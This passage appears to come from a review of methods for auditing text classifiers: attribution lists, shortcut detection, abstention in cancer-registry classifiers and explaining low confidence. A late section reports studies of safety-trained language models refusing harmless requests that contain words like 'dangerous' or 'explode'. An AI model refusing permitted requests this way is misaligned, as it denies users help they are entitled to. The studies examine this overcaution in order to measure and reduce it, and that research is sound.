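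Reports near the centre had too little information. Some breast cancer reports there contained none of the words "ductal", "lobular" and "mixed", yet the classifier correctly labelled them ductal carcinoma. The team attributes these labels to the cancer site alone. "Ductal" and "breast" had weights of 0.82 and 0.45 on the same component. Since 73% of breast reports are ductal, "breast" is good evidence for ductal carcinoma in these registries, but it does not help tell one breast cancer from another. An auditor should treat the classifier's reliance on "breast" as a possible shortcut, even though the labels were correct.

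The remaining errors came from overlapping classes. Adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are both types of non-small cell carcinoma, but the classifier treats all three as separate answers. Among the abstentions, the non-small cell reports lay between the two more specific types or branched off from small cell carcinoma, which also has the word "small" in its name, rather than forming their own ray.

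The method is better at explaining common errors than at finding rare shortcuts, because principal components follow the largest differences between reports. In a matrix of 13,000 reports, the laboratory name that scores 0.9 in 20 reports would have a variance of about 0.0012, compared with 0.125 for the first lung component and 0.0032 for the fifth. The threshold in step 3 might remove the name even earlier, since it uses the sum. An auditor therefore still needs a list ranked by the mean. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) instead reduces a large collection of local explanations to a small set that represents the rest.

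Dhaubhadel and colleagues suggest leaving noisy and uninformative reports out of the training data, having experts annotate the conflicting ones, and penalising confusion between related classes less heavily. They acknowledge they have not shown that any of these changes improves the classifier. The journal version, *Global Explainability of A Deep Abstaining Classifier for Cancer Pathology Reports* (2026), describes the classifier as deployed for the registries and still presents the changes as suggestions.

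### Lists made from the labels alone

An auditor can also draw up a list of suspicious words without a classifier. *Competency Problems* (2021) does this for SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, by comparing how often a word occurs with a label with how often one would expect it to:

z = (p̂ − p_0) / √(p_0(1 − p_0) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p_0 is the expected share, which is 1/3 because SNLI has three labels. If a word occurs 100 times and half of those are in contradictions, z is 3.5. If it occurs 400 times with the same share, z is 7.1.

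A z of 3.5 would be convincing for a single word chosen in advance, but SNLI has about 28,000 different words. Testing each at a significance level of 1% would produce about 280 false alarms even if no word were linked to a label. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1% by the number of tests, which raises the required z to about 5. Even with this correction, *Competency Problems* found very many linked words. *CKBP v2* (2023) applied the same test to an evaluation set for commonsense knowledge and flagged only 83 of 3,852 words, after excluding those that occurred fewer than 20 times. Since z grows with n, a very weak link can pass the test in a large corpus, so the list should also give the share p̂.

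The list of words linked to the labels contains associations that a classifier could have learned from the dataset, whether or not it uses them, but misses those learned in pretraining. Comparing it with the attribution list helps to identify where an association came from. A word near the top of both lists probably reflects an association learned from this dataset. A word with high attribution scores but no link to the labels may reflect pretraining, a combination with other words, or a fault in the scoring method.

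*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) looks for phrases associated with the classifier's predictions rather than the true labels, then tests those phrases in neutral contexts.

### Comparing top words across datasets

An attribution list mixes shortcuts with words the classifier should use. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, try to separate them automatically. They compute an average attention score for each word in a BERT classifier, with a penalty for rare words. They then run the same classifier on a second dataset, rescale both sets of scores from 0 to 1, and subtract one from the other. The subtraction is meant to separate words like "great", which should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, from words like "Spielberg", which should matter only in film reviews.

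Words such as "delicious" are legitimate evidence, but they also matter in only one kind of review, so the final step replaces each suspect word with synonyms. If accuracy hardly changes, the word comes off the list. In one review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" reversed the classifier's prediction.

Three crowd workers then judged whether each listed word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they considered shortcuts.

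| Dataset | Attention scores | After comparing datasets | After synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

For film reviews, most of the improvement came from the synonym test, and the comparison between datasets added little. For kitchen products, the first list was already mostly shortcuts, including brand names such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". The workers judged only whether a word determines the sentiment, so these figures do not confirm that the classifier depends on each word.

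A stronger check used biographies of surgeons and physicians from a dataset deliberately built so that gender predicted occupation. Six of the top ten words were gendered, and the top 50 included nine of the 12 gendered words Wang and colleagues were looking for.

Attention weights are a questionable starting point, but integrated gradients gave similar results, with shortcuts making up 34% of the top 50 terms for film reviews and 60% for Yelp. The strength of the penalty for rare words made a difference, although the team describes the method as not very sensitive to it. The top-50 lists at the weakest and strongest penalties shared only 28 words.

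Comparing datasets also misses any shortcut that works in both. A rating such as "10/10" could be as useful to a classifier of product reviews as to one of film reviews. A cancer registry could compare reports from Louisiana and Kentucky to find phrases used by laboratories in one state, but it would miss a phrase inserted by reporting software that both states use.

### Chance findings and held-out documents

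If an auditor ranks thousands of words by mean score, some will almost certainly reach the top by chance, because one or two unusual documents can give a rare word a high mean. A minimum count, such as the 20 occurrences required in *CKBP v2*, removes the worst cases. The auditor can check the remaining words by building the list on half of the documents and testing it on the other half.

Suppose the first half yields 50 suspect words. In the second half, the auditor compares each word's mean score with the scores of randomly chosen words that occur about as often. With 50 tests instead of 28,000, the Bonferroni-corrected threshold for a two-sided test falls from a z of about 5.1 to about 3.7. The auditor can also repeat the deletion test of van der Linden and colleagues on the second half, so that the documents used to test a word don't affect its rank.

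The two halves must not share patients. One tumour may have several reports with the same label and much of the same wording. If these reports were split between the halves, a word copied from one to the next would falsely appear confirmed. If the suspected shortcut is a laboratory's wording, each half also needs reports from that laboratory, or a real shortcut will fail the test.

A word that passes the test on new documents is a stable feature of this classifier, but retraining can change which words a classifier uses. The registry should therefore rebuild the list whenever it replaces the model.

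## Finding the terms behind an abstention

An audit also has to cover the documents a classifier leaves unlabeled. If a cancer registry's classifier abstains whenever a report uses one laboratory's wording, staff will have to code that laboratory's reports by hand, and the classifier's accuracy on the reports it does label won't reveal the problem. The scoring methods are the same as for a predicted class, but the auditor first has to decide which output represents the abstention, and that depends on how the developer built abstention into the classifier.

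### Confidence thresholds and a learned abstention class

The simplest way to let a classifier abstain, known as giving it a reject option, is to set a confidence threshold. The developer trains an ordinary classifier and withholds any answer whose probability is below, say, 0.9. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of documents the classifier answers, and usually lowers risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

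A fair comparison of two models' risk needs equal coverage, meaning that both answer the same share of questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

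The alternative is to train the classifier to abstain. A deep abstaining classifier, such as the one in the histology study, abstains when its extra "no answer" output has the highest probability. The training documents have no "abstain" labels, so the classifier learns when to use this output from its errors on the real classes.

Training a language model to abstain and setting a threshold on a strong confidence measure can be equally good ways to choose which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on three models and three sets of factual questions, with both methods answering the same share of questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions the trained model declined to answer were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold. The trained model still made fewer errors, because its training had also improved its answers.

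The difference is larger for an audit. With a threshold, a word can cause an abstention only by making the class probabilities less decisive. A deep abstaining classifier has a separate logit for abstention, which a word can raise directly even when the rest of the document points clearly to one class.

### The abstaining loss

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, introduced the deep abstaining classifier as a way to learn from data with unreliable labels. For one training document, let q be the probability of abstention. The rest, 1 − q, is left for the real classes, and the correct class gets some share of it. The cross-entropy c is minus the natural logarithm of that share. With a penalty a for abstaining, the loss is

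L = (1 − q) · c + a · log(1 / (1 − q))

Raising q shrinks the first term, so abstaining reduces the loss from a likely mistake, but it also increases the second term. If the penalty is very large, the classifier never abstains, and if it is near zero, the classifier can abstain on everything with almost no loss.

To find the best balance for a given c, write r = 1 − q for the retained probability. The loss becomes rc − a log r, and its slope with respect to r is c − a/r. The slope is zero at

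r = a / c

If c is greater than a, this value is below 1 and gives the lowest loss. Otherwise, the loss keeps falling until r reaches 1, so it is best not to abstain.

Suppose the correct class gets 60% of the real classes' probability, so that c = 0.51, and let the penalty a be 0.2. The loss is lowest when the real classes together keep 0.2 / 0.51, or about 0.39, of the total probability, which leaves 0.61 for abstention. This is more than any real class can have, so the classifier abstains, and its loss drops from 0.510 to 0.387. If the correct class gets 90%, c is only 0.105, which is below the penalty, so abstaining would increase the loss.

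The classifier can't compute c for a new document because it doesn't have the correct label, so it has to use the text to recognise the kinds of document on which it did badly in training. Suppose 60% of the training reports with a certain phrase are labelled with one cancer type and 40% with another, and nothing else in the text separates them. The best the classifier can do is split the real classes' probability 60:40. The average c is then 0.67, and the best retained probability is 0.30. The classifier therefore learns to associate the phrase with abstention in the same way as it learns to associate other words with a class.

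Thulasidasan and colleagues traced an image classifier's abstentions to a smudge they had added to its training data. They smudged 10% of the training images and gave those images random labels. The trained classifier abstained on most of the smudged test images and on few others. A map of the regions of a smudged image that mattered most for abstaining showed little besides the smudge, and the classifier labelled the same image correctly once the smudge was removed. An auditor can test the scoring method on text in a similar way by adding an invented phrase to some training reports, randomising their labels, and checking that the method ranks the phrase first among the terms behind the abstentions.

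Another experiment randomised the labels of all the monkey images. An ordinary network gave many monkeys in the test set a class probability of at least 0.9, and most of these confident answers were wrong, so a confidence threshold would have accepted them. The abstaining classifier gave no answer for about 80% of the monkeys. Over the whole test set, though, its advantage at equal coverage was small.

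The terms behind abstentions can also change during training. Thulasidasan and colleagues proved that with a fixed penalty for abstaining, long enough training drives the abstention rate to either 0 or 100%. If the penalty is too low, the classifier soon abstains on everything and stops learning. Otherwise it gradually memorises the training labels, even random ones, until abstaining no longer lowers the loss. The researchers therefore increase the penalty step by step and use a validation set to decide when to stop. An auditor should score the exact version that will be used, because a version with a different penalty or longer training may abstain on different documents.

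### Choosing what to explain

When a deep abstaining classifier abstains, the auditor can explain the abstention logit, the logit of the runner-up (the real class with the highest score), or the difference between them. The table shows how this choice changes the attributions for an invented report in which only four words matter and the runner-up is breast cancer.

| Word | Abstention | Runner-up (breast) | Abstention minus runner-up |
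|---|---|---|---|
| "metastatic" | +2.0 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| "breast" | −0.4 | +1.2 | −1.6 |
| "carcinoma" | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| "node" | +0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

A positive score for the abstention logit means that the word raised that logit, but not necessarily that it made abstention more likely. "Carcinoma" scores 0.8 but has no effect on the choice between abstaining and answering "breast". "Node" also has a positive score, although it favours answering.

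A positive score for the runner-up means the word supports the answer the classifier withheld. "Metastatic" is the main cause of this abstention, but its score has the smallest magnitude of the four because most of its effect is on the abstention logit. Dhaubhadel and colleagues used this target in their histology study, so their scores for abstained reports show which diagnosis the words favoured but can miss words that led the classifier to abstain.

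A positive score for the difference means that the word favoured abstaining over answering with the runner-up, which is usually what an auditor wants to know. The scores add up to the margin by which abstention won. With gradient times input, integrated gradients or Shapley values, the auditor can get them by subtracting the runner-up's scores from those for abstention, but this doesn't work with gradient norms. The difference involves only one real class, so if breast and lung cancer were close, the auditor should also score breast minus lung to see which words favoured each.

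LIME normally explains a probability. A word with a positive score for the probability of abstention lowered the combined probability of the real classes, so this target behaves more like the logit difference than like the abstention logit alone.

### Abstentions on cancer pathology reports

Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, used LIME to study the abstentions of an earlier classifier for the US cancer registries. They split about 320,000 reports from Louisiana and Kentucky into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. For each report, the classifier predicted the organ where the cancer began (the site, with 70 classes), the exact location within the organ (the subsite, 314), the histology (547), the side of the body (laterality, 7), the tumour's behaviour (4) and its grade (9). It had a separate abstention output for each of these six predictions.

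The registries wanted the classifier to abstain on no more than half of the reports and to be at least 95% accurate on the rest. When it couldn't meet both targets, the team prioritized the abstention limit. They also tested the classifier on reports from the Utah and New Jersey registries, which had supplied no training data. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy without abstention | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Abstained, Utah and New Jersey | Accuracy when answering, Utah and New Jersey |
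|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 97.9 | 0.0 | 97.9 | 0.0 | 96.6 |
| Site | 92.0 | 24.5 | 98.8 | 28.9 | 98.1 |
| Laterality | 91.3 | 43.9 | 98.5 | 48.2 | 97.4 |
| Histology | 77.6 | 38.8 | 90.3 | 47.4 | 87.9 |
| Grade | 76.7 | 24.1 | 83.4 | 29.7 | 78.2 |
| Subsite | 65.1 | 20.4 | 73.7 | 21.7 | 71.4 |

Behaviour, site and laterality reached the 95% target. On the reports that the abstaining classifier classified, an ordinary classifier of the same design was about as accurate (98.75% against 98.80% for site). The gain therefore came from setting difficult reports aside rather than from classifying the remaining ones more accurately.

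Coverage falls quickly when a registry needs several facts from the same report, because the classifier abstains on different reports for different tasks. It predicted all four of site, behaviour, histology and laterality for only 33% of reports, and all four were correct in 90% of those. With grade included, it predicted all five for 28% of reports, and all five were correct in 76% of those.

In Utah and New Jersey, abstention rose on every task except behaviour, and accuracy fell one to five points. The penalty was unchanged, so a penalty that gives an acceptable abstention rate in one registry may not do so in another.

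To find the terms behind abstentions on the site, the team took 320 correctly classified reports and 320 abstained reports for each of breast, lung and prostate cancer. They ran LIME with 100,000 altered texts per report and kept the 40 words that mattered most, for or against. For eight words per cancer, they then counted how many reports contained the word, how often LIME picked it, and how often its most important occurrence had a positive score. These are the counts in breast cancer reports for the word stem "metast", which covers "metastasis" and "metastatic":

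| | Correct reports | Abstained reports |
|---|---|---|
| Contained "metast" | 150 of 320 (47%) | 171 of 320 (53%) |
| LIME picked it | 101 of 150 (67%) | 154 of 171 (90%) |
| Its score was positive | 0 of 101 (0%) | 109 of 154 (71%) |

A keyword search would barely separate the two groups, since chance could easily produce the difference between 47% and 53% (p = 0.11). When the team tested how often LIME picked the word and with which sign, p fell to about 5 × 10⁻³⁹. They concluded that LIME is much better than keyword counts at identifying what determines an abstention.

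Metastasis is a sensible cause of abstentions. The registries label each report by the organ where the cancer began, but a report on a metastasis describes tissue from somewhere else, so its text can easily suggest the wrong organ.

### What the signs can show

Much of the contrast between 0% and 71% follows from the way the team ran LIME. They used it to explain the winning class in each report, which was "breast" for the correct reports and abstention for the abstained ones, so a positive score means something different in each group. Suppose "metast" had exactly the same effect in every report, lowering the probability of breast cancer and raising that of abstention. It would then have a negative score in every correct report and a positive score in every abstained one, and the test would show a very large difference between the groups.

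The word "breast" illustrates the problem. It scored positive in all 320 correct reports but in only 12 of the 198 abstained reports where LIME picked it, and this difference had the lowest p-value in the study, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷⁰. Yet the word had nearly the same effect in both groups, since it counted for breast cancer in the correct reports and against abstention in the abstained ones.

The abstained reports still provide some evidence by themselves. "Metast" favoured abstention in 109 of the 154, well above half (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷), and counted against it in the other 45. Testing whether the word has a stronger effect in abstained reports than in correct ones would require comparing attribution scores for the probability of abstention in both groups.

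The finding about "metast" also holds only for breast cancer. The next table shows how often each word favoured abstention among the abstained reports where LIME picked it.

| Word | Breast | Lung | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "metast" | 109 of 154 | 55 of 176 | 39 of 107 |
| "primary" | 87 of 109 | 29 of 75 | 23 of 51 |
| "malignan" | 79 of 111 | 38 of 109 | 29 of 69 |
| "lymph" | 36 of 115 | 21 of 68 | 5 of 63 |
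| "node" | 8 of 119 | 6 of 67 | 4 of 46 |
| Name of the organ | 12 of 198 | 44 of 139 | 20 of 210 |

In abstained reports on lung and prostate cancer, "metast" counted against abstention about two times out of three. "Node" counted against it more than 90% of the time for all three cancers, and "lymph" did so in most cases. The paper's conclusion nevertheless lists lymph nodes among the concepts positively associated with abstention. Its discussion offers a more convincing interpretation, that the particular lymph nodes a pathologist examines may help identify the cancer. Nodes from the armpit, for example, suggest breast cancer.

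There is better evidence that reports mentioning several organs cause abstentions. Dhaubhadel and colleagues read the unusual reports in which "lung", "breast" or "prostate" favoured abstention and found that they discussed more than one part of the body. This finding doesn't depend on comparing signs between groups. However, they don't say how many other reports also discussed several organs.

The team's choice of the eight words is another weakness. They looked at the 20 words LIME picked most often in each group, selected those a domain expert would find useful for telling correct and abstained reports apart, and tested them on the same reports. Their correction for multiple tests covers the 24 combinations of word and cancer but not the words they passed over. Several p-values would remain significant under a far stricter correction. The larger problem is that a word with no obvious medical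 relevance had little chance of being tested.

For breast cancer, the words LIME picked most often included "left" in reports the classifier got right and "right" in reports on which it abstained. Both words suggest a paired organ, but they should do so equally. The difference may be chance, or the classifier may have learned a shortcut from one registry's data. Neither word was among the eight that the team tested. An auditor should keep such words on the list and test them on held-out reports.

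### Explaining low confidence

In a threshold system, the obvious abstention score is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the predicted class. Anything that raises p lowers 1 − p by the same amount, so each word's score for abstention is its score for the predicted class with the sign reversed. The auditor therefore only needs to read the existing list in reverse order.

Chen, Du and Ji (2022), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, looked for words that lowered the confidence of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers of film reviews, toxic comments and political tweets. They scored words by removing one at a time and by estimating Shapley values. One classifier correctly labelled a film review positive with 69% confidence, which rose to 93% when they removed "dreadful" and "hard". On 1,000 test documents from each dataset, both methods identified words that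 lowered confidence, but Shapley values did so better overall.

When Chen and colleagues combined the scores across film reviews, they found two kinds of word that contributed to low confidence. Some were strong evidence for the opposite label, such as "great" in a review the classifier labelled negative. Others were negations such as "not" and "no", which an auditor would have missed by reading only the top words for each label, because they did not stand out among the words supporting either one.

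Negative scores identify words that count as evidence against the predicted class, but confidence can also be low because a document contains little evidence of any kind. A pathology report with no diagnostic terms may fall below the confidence threshold even though no word has a large negative score. The auditor can recognise these cases because all the scores are small.

When a classifier has many classes, an auditor may prefer to explain a measure of uncertainty that uses all the class probabilities, such as entropy. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, warn that the standard forms of SHAP and integrated gradients adapt poorly to such measures.

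Shapley values can fail when two words conflict. Suppose "great" adds 2 to the logit for a positive review and "dreadful" subtracts 2, and let the uncertainty be 1 minus the probability of the likelier class. The uncertainty is 0.5 with neither word, 0.12 with either word alone and 0.5 again with both. Adding "great" first lowers the uncertainty by 0.38, and adding it second raises it by 0.38. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, which is 0, and the same is true of "dreadful". The classifier is uncertain about the review only because these words conflict, but Shapley values attribute none of the uncertainty to either word, because the empty text is just as uncertain as the full one. Leaving out one word at a time works better here, since removing either word lowers the uncertainty by 0.38.

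Several methods do not use an empty text as the point of comparison. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *CUE*, alter a text classifier's internal representation of a document, find the dimensions that change the classifier's uncertainty, and trace these back to the input. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) scores each feature of a patient's data by how poorly a model reconstructs it, which picks out unusual values rather than conflicting ones.

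The method in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) requires the auditor to see only whether the system answered, so it works for both thresholds and learned abstention. It generates many inputs similar to the rejected one, records which of them the system accepts, and fits a linear model or a small decision tree to the outcomes.

Researchers have tested explanations of uncertainty less than explanations of predictions. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller (2026) applied eight metrics to explanations of uncertainty on tabular and image data and concluded that no single metric is enough. One metric checks whether the feature scores reflect a deliberate increase in a model's uncertainty, much as they should reflect a planted cue.

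### Language models that decline to answer

Developers who use a language model as a classifier often let it abstain by adding a label such as "Unknown". The option itself can cause abstentions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested three models on two sets of logic problems and replaced "Unknown" with random words. When the extra option was "Triangular", the models still chose it for more than 30% of the problems in one set and 14–21% in the other. No replacement word changed the abstention rate by more than 6.2 points. An auditor who scored only the words of each problem would miss this cause, so the instructions and the list of options need attribution scores too.

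Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that giving models an option to abstain on multiple-choice medical questions generally made them more uncertain than removing facts needed for the answer. Some models, including GPT-4.1, did not follow this pattern consistently.

A single option to abstain can also combine decisions with different causes. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, let three models choose between making a diagnosis, asking for more information and passing the case to a clinician. They used 50 synthetic patients and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence on each, which gave 200 cases. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of them. Even with all the evidence, the Qwen model asked for more in half of the cases. If a classifier has only one abstention output, feature attribution lists words that signal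 missing information together with words that signal a case for a specialist.

Language models may also abstain because their confidence is low, not only in response to wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) predicts abstention on 1,000 questions from the model's confidence, controlling for each question's difficulty and ten components of its embedding, which stand for features such as topic and question type. These controls help distinguish abstention due to low confidence from a learned habit of abstaining on certain kinds of question. An auditor can add the same controls when checking whether a suspect word predicts abstention.

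*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the wording of a question doesn't fully predict whether a model will decline it. In a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, a simple classifier that read the model's late internal state predicted this 9.6 percentage points better than features of the question did. But the signal was narrow, since the model nearly always declined with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023" and the tokens most closely tied to the signal were all forms of "as". A fixed opening like this gives the auditor a convenient attribution target, which is the logit of its first token minus the logit of the token that would begin a normal answer.

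### Words that trigger refusals of harmless requests

Safety training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests, and they sometimes refuse harmless ones that contain similar words. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) applied gradient-based attribution to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a request for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor at a party". Words such as "dangerous" and "explode" scored highest. Across a larger set of harmless requests, "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" often did. The paper calls this shortcut learning, but high scores on plausible trigger words don't prove that those words caused the refusals.

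Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, compared scoring methods on prompts in which annotators had marked the words likely to cause a refusal. SHAP matched the marked words with an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients with 0.76 and removing one token at a time with 0.71. The annotations record what people expected to trigger a refusal, so the ranking shows which explanations are most plausible but not which are most faithful to the model.

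Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, point out that harmful requests in safety training data also contain harmless phrases such as "Can you help me", which a model can learn to associate with refusal. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office became one about retrieving them "legally and securely".

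Before safety training, a Llama 3 model refused 4% of these cleaned requests. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary instructions, it refused 71%. The rate fell to 64% and then 45% as paraphrases moved further from the original wording, which suggests that the wording was part of the cause. When trained only on refusals, the model refused 100% of the cleaned requests, but this result is less informative because a model trained that way may refuse almost anything.

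Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Which Words a Model Fears*, a study of eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word with little influence changed the rate by at most 2 points.

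Zhang and colleagues also built a global list of triggers. They measured how a model's internal state just before its response differed when a prompt ended in a harm-related word rather than a neutral one. Averaging this difference over many prompts and words gave a direction associated with refusal. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, they then added each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, and ranked the words by how far they moved the state in that direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest.

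As with lists for a predicted class, the ranking depended on the choice of documents. When the researchers repeated it with harmless prompts that the model normally answers, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.32 with the first. Adding the new ranking's top ten words to 20 more prompts of the same kind raised the refusal rate by 37 points more than adding neutral words did, so it did identify real triggers.

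Attention weights would not have revealed these triggers. Where the Qwen model's response begins, its attention to a harm-related word was no higher than to a neutral one, and most of the shift towards refusal came from other parts of its late layers. The triggers also differ between models. The other seven models' rankings correlated with the Qwen model's at between 0.36 and 0.76, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. A list of triggers from one model can suggest words to test in another, but it can't replace scores from the model being audited.

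## Comparing the terms with domain reasoning

A list of terms for a predicted class or for abstentions shows what a classifier appears to rely on. Someone who knows the domain still has to decide which terms are a problem, and researchers disagree about what standard to apply.

### The dispute over "spurious"

*Competency Problems* sets the strictest standard by treating every link between a single word and a label as spurious in tasks that require understanding language. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. The paper accepts that the word is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels, but objects that a machine can exploit it without understanding how people express sentiment.

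Almost any word in a large dataset fails this standard. Suppose "amazing" would occur equally often with both labels, but the people collecting the examples reject a fraction r of the negative ones that contain it. The share of positive examples among the remaining ones with the word is then 1/(2 − r), which is 0.56 if r is 0.2. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't change this share, but makes its deviation from one half more statistically significant.

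Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that such links are not all alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also easy to imagine, unlike reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

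A word can also matter without predicting anything by itself. If reviewers write "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often, no single word is correlated with a label, yet swapping either word in a phrase for its opposite reverses the sentiment. A correlation test can therefore flag harmless words and miss decisive ones. Eisenstein concludes that defining "spurious" meaningfully requires domain knowledge.

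Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that some correlations carry knowledge worth keeping. Readers fill gaps in a text with default assumptions, such as that a person who receives a gift is happy. A classifier trained on data without any such correlations could not learn these defaults. The link between "breast" and ductal carcinoma in the registries' pathology reports is such a default. It is usually right, but more specific information in the report should override it.

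Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer two measures for sorting such cases. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if another fitting word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both. "Not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, as does the "no" in "no evidence of malignancy" in a pathology report. A good classifier must use such words, but only together with other words. Joshi and colleagues call a feature more spurious the less sufficient it is, and they admit that this may make every word in a language somewhat spurious.

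In practice, researchers use the term "spurious correlation" for several problems. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it would not generalise to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could cause harm (28%) or was not what a human would use (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason.

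A broad definition can still be useful if one keeps only the patterns that the classifier uses, as Ravuru and Srivastava did. On film reviews, this left them with no patterns. That result calls for some caution, because Ross and colleagues had found an IMDB classifier that relied on ratings such as "7/10", and a search can only confirm patterns that are among its candidates.

A hospital or registry usually wants correct labels rather than proof that a machine understands language, so Eisenstein's standard suits an audit better. The warning in *Competency Problems* still applies when a classifier gives too much weight to good evidence, such as the film ratings.

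### Five classes of term

An auditor can turn these distinctions into a sorting scheme:

| Class | Test | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | An expert would cite the term as a reason for the label | "Anticoagulation" as a reason to protect a patient against stomach bleeding |
| Proxy | The term often accompanies the evidence but is not the evidence | "Anti-infection" treatment in place of a diagnosis of sepsis |
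| Documentation artifact | The term reflects how people or software produced the record | A follow-up question that an interviewer asks only some patients |
| Information from after the decision point | The term records the decision or outcome that the classifier should predict | "Dispo", short for disposition, in a forecast of discharge |
| Sensitive attribute | The term reveals a patient's membership of a group, such as a gender | "She" in a summary that a model checks for hypertension |

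A term's class depends on the label and the intended use as well as the word. "Discharge" gives away the answer in a forecast of when a patient will go home, but it may be direct evidence in a note about an infected wound. Gender is relevant to some diagnoses, so a term in the last class should be checked for a medical justification rather than removed automatically. The discharge summaries that Sakib and colleagues edited offered no such justification, yet changing a gender word often changed the model's answer.

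A term can also belong to two classes. The underscores that replace names in Miok and colleagues' hospital records are documentation artifacts, but they may also be a proxy for a long stay. The auditor should record both classes because they suggest different failures. The underscores may disappear when the hospital changes its software, and they may mislead the classifier about patients whose records are unusually long for some other reason.

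### Ten terms compared with a guideline

Severely ill or injured patients can develop bleeding lesions in the stomach lining, and hospitals often give them acid-suppressing drugs as a precaution. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease*, trained classifiers to find notes that mention a reason for this precaution. They took 14 accepted reasons from a Chinese national guideline, and two clinical pharmacists labelled 3,695 progress notes from 66 patients. Only 11% of the notes mentioned a reason. The best classifier, a set of decision trees, had an F1 score of 0.727 on notes from ten patients held out from training.

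The team ranked terms by their mean absolute SHAP value and compared the top ten with the guideline. They judged two to be direct matches, "anticoagulation" and "trauma", and seven to be indirect matches: "fracture", "bleeding", "injury", "cerebral infarction", "infection", "anti-infection" and "postoperative". They described the remaining term, "meniscus injury", as an indirect match or an artifact, because torn knee cartilage is usually a minor problem.

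A written guideline makes the comparison more objective but still requires judgement. The guideline lists cerebrovascular accidents, which include cerebral infarctions, so "cerebral infarction" could count as a direct match. "Trauma" is a looser match because the guideline requires severe trauma or multiple injuries. "Postoperative" is also a loose match, because only operations longer than three hours qualify.

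The ranking by absolute value also doesn't show whether "meniscus injury" counted for or against a reason to give the drug. If it counted in favor, the classifier was probably responding to "injury" without regard to severity. If it counted against, it may have corrected the score for "injury", as an expert would want. The auditor needs to know the sign before calling the term an artifact.

Jiang and colleagues also had two pharmacists independently read all the errors. One note described a suspected small haemorrhage around the brain, and the classifier gave it a 99% probability of containing a reason for the drug. They attribute this error to the word "bleeding", which the classifier apparently used without distinguishing a new brain scan finding from a history of stomach bleeding. However, bleeding around the brain can be a form of stroke, so the negative label is also worth checking.

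Another note recorded that an operation began at 1 pm and ended at 6 pm. Five hours meets the guideline's threshold, but the classifier gave the note a probability of only 4%. The evidence is the difference between two times, so it would never appear on a list of terms. To find omissions like this, the auditor has to ask experts what they would look for as well as what they think of the classifier's terms.

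### Irrelevant words and wrong labels

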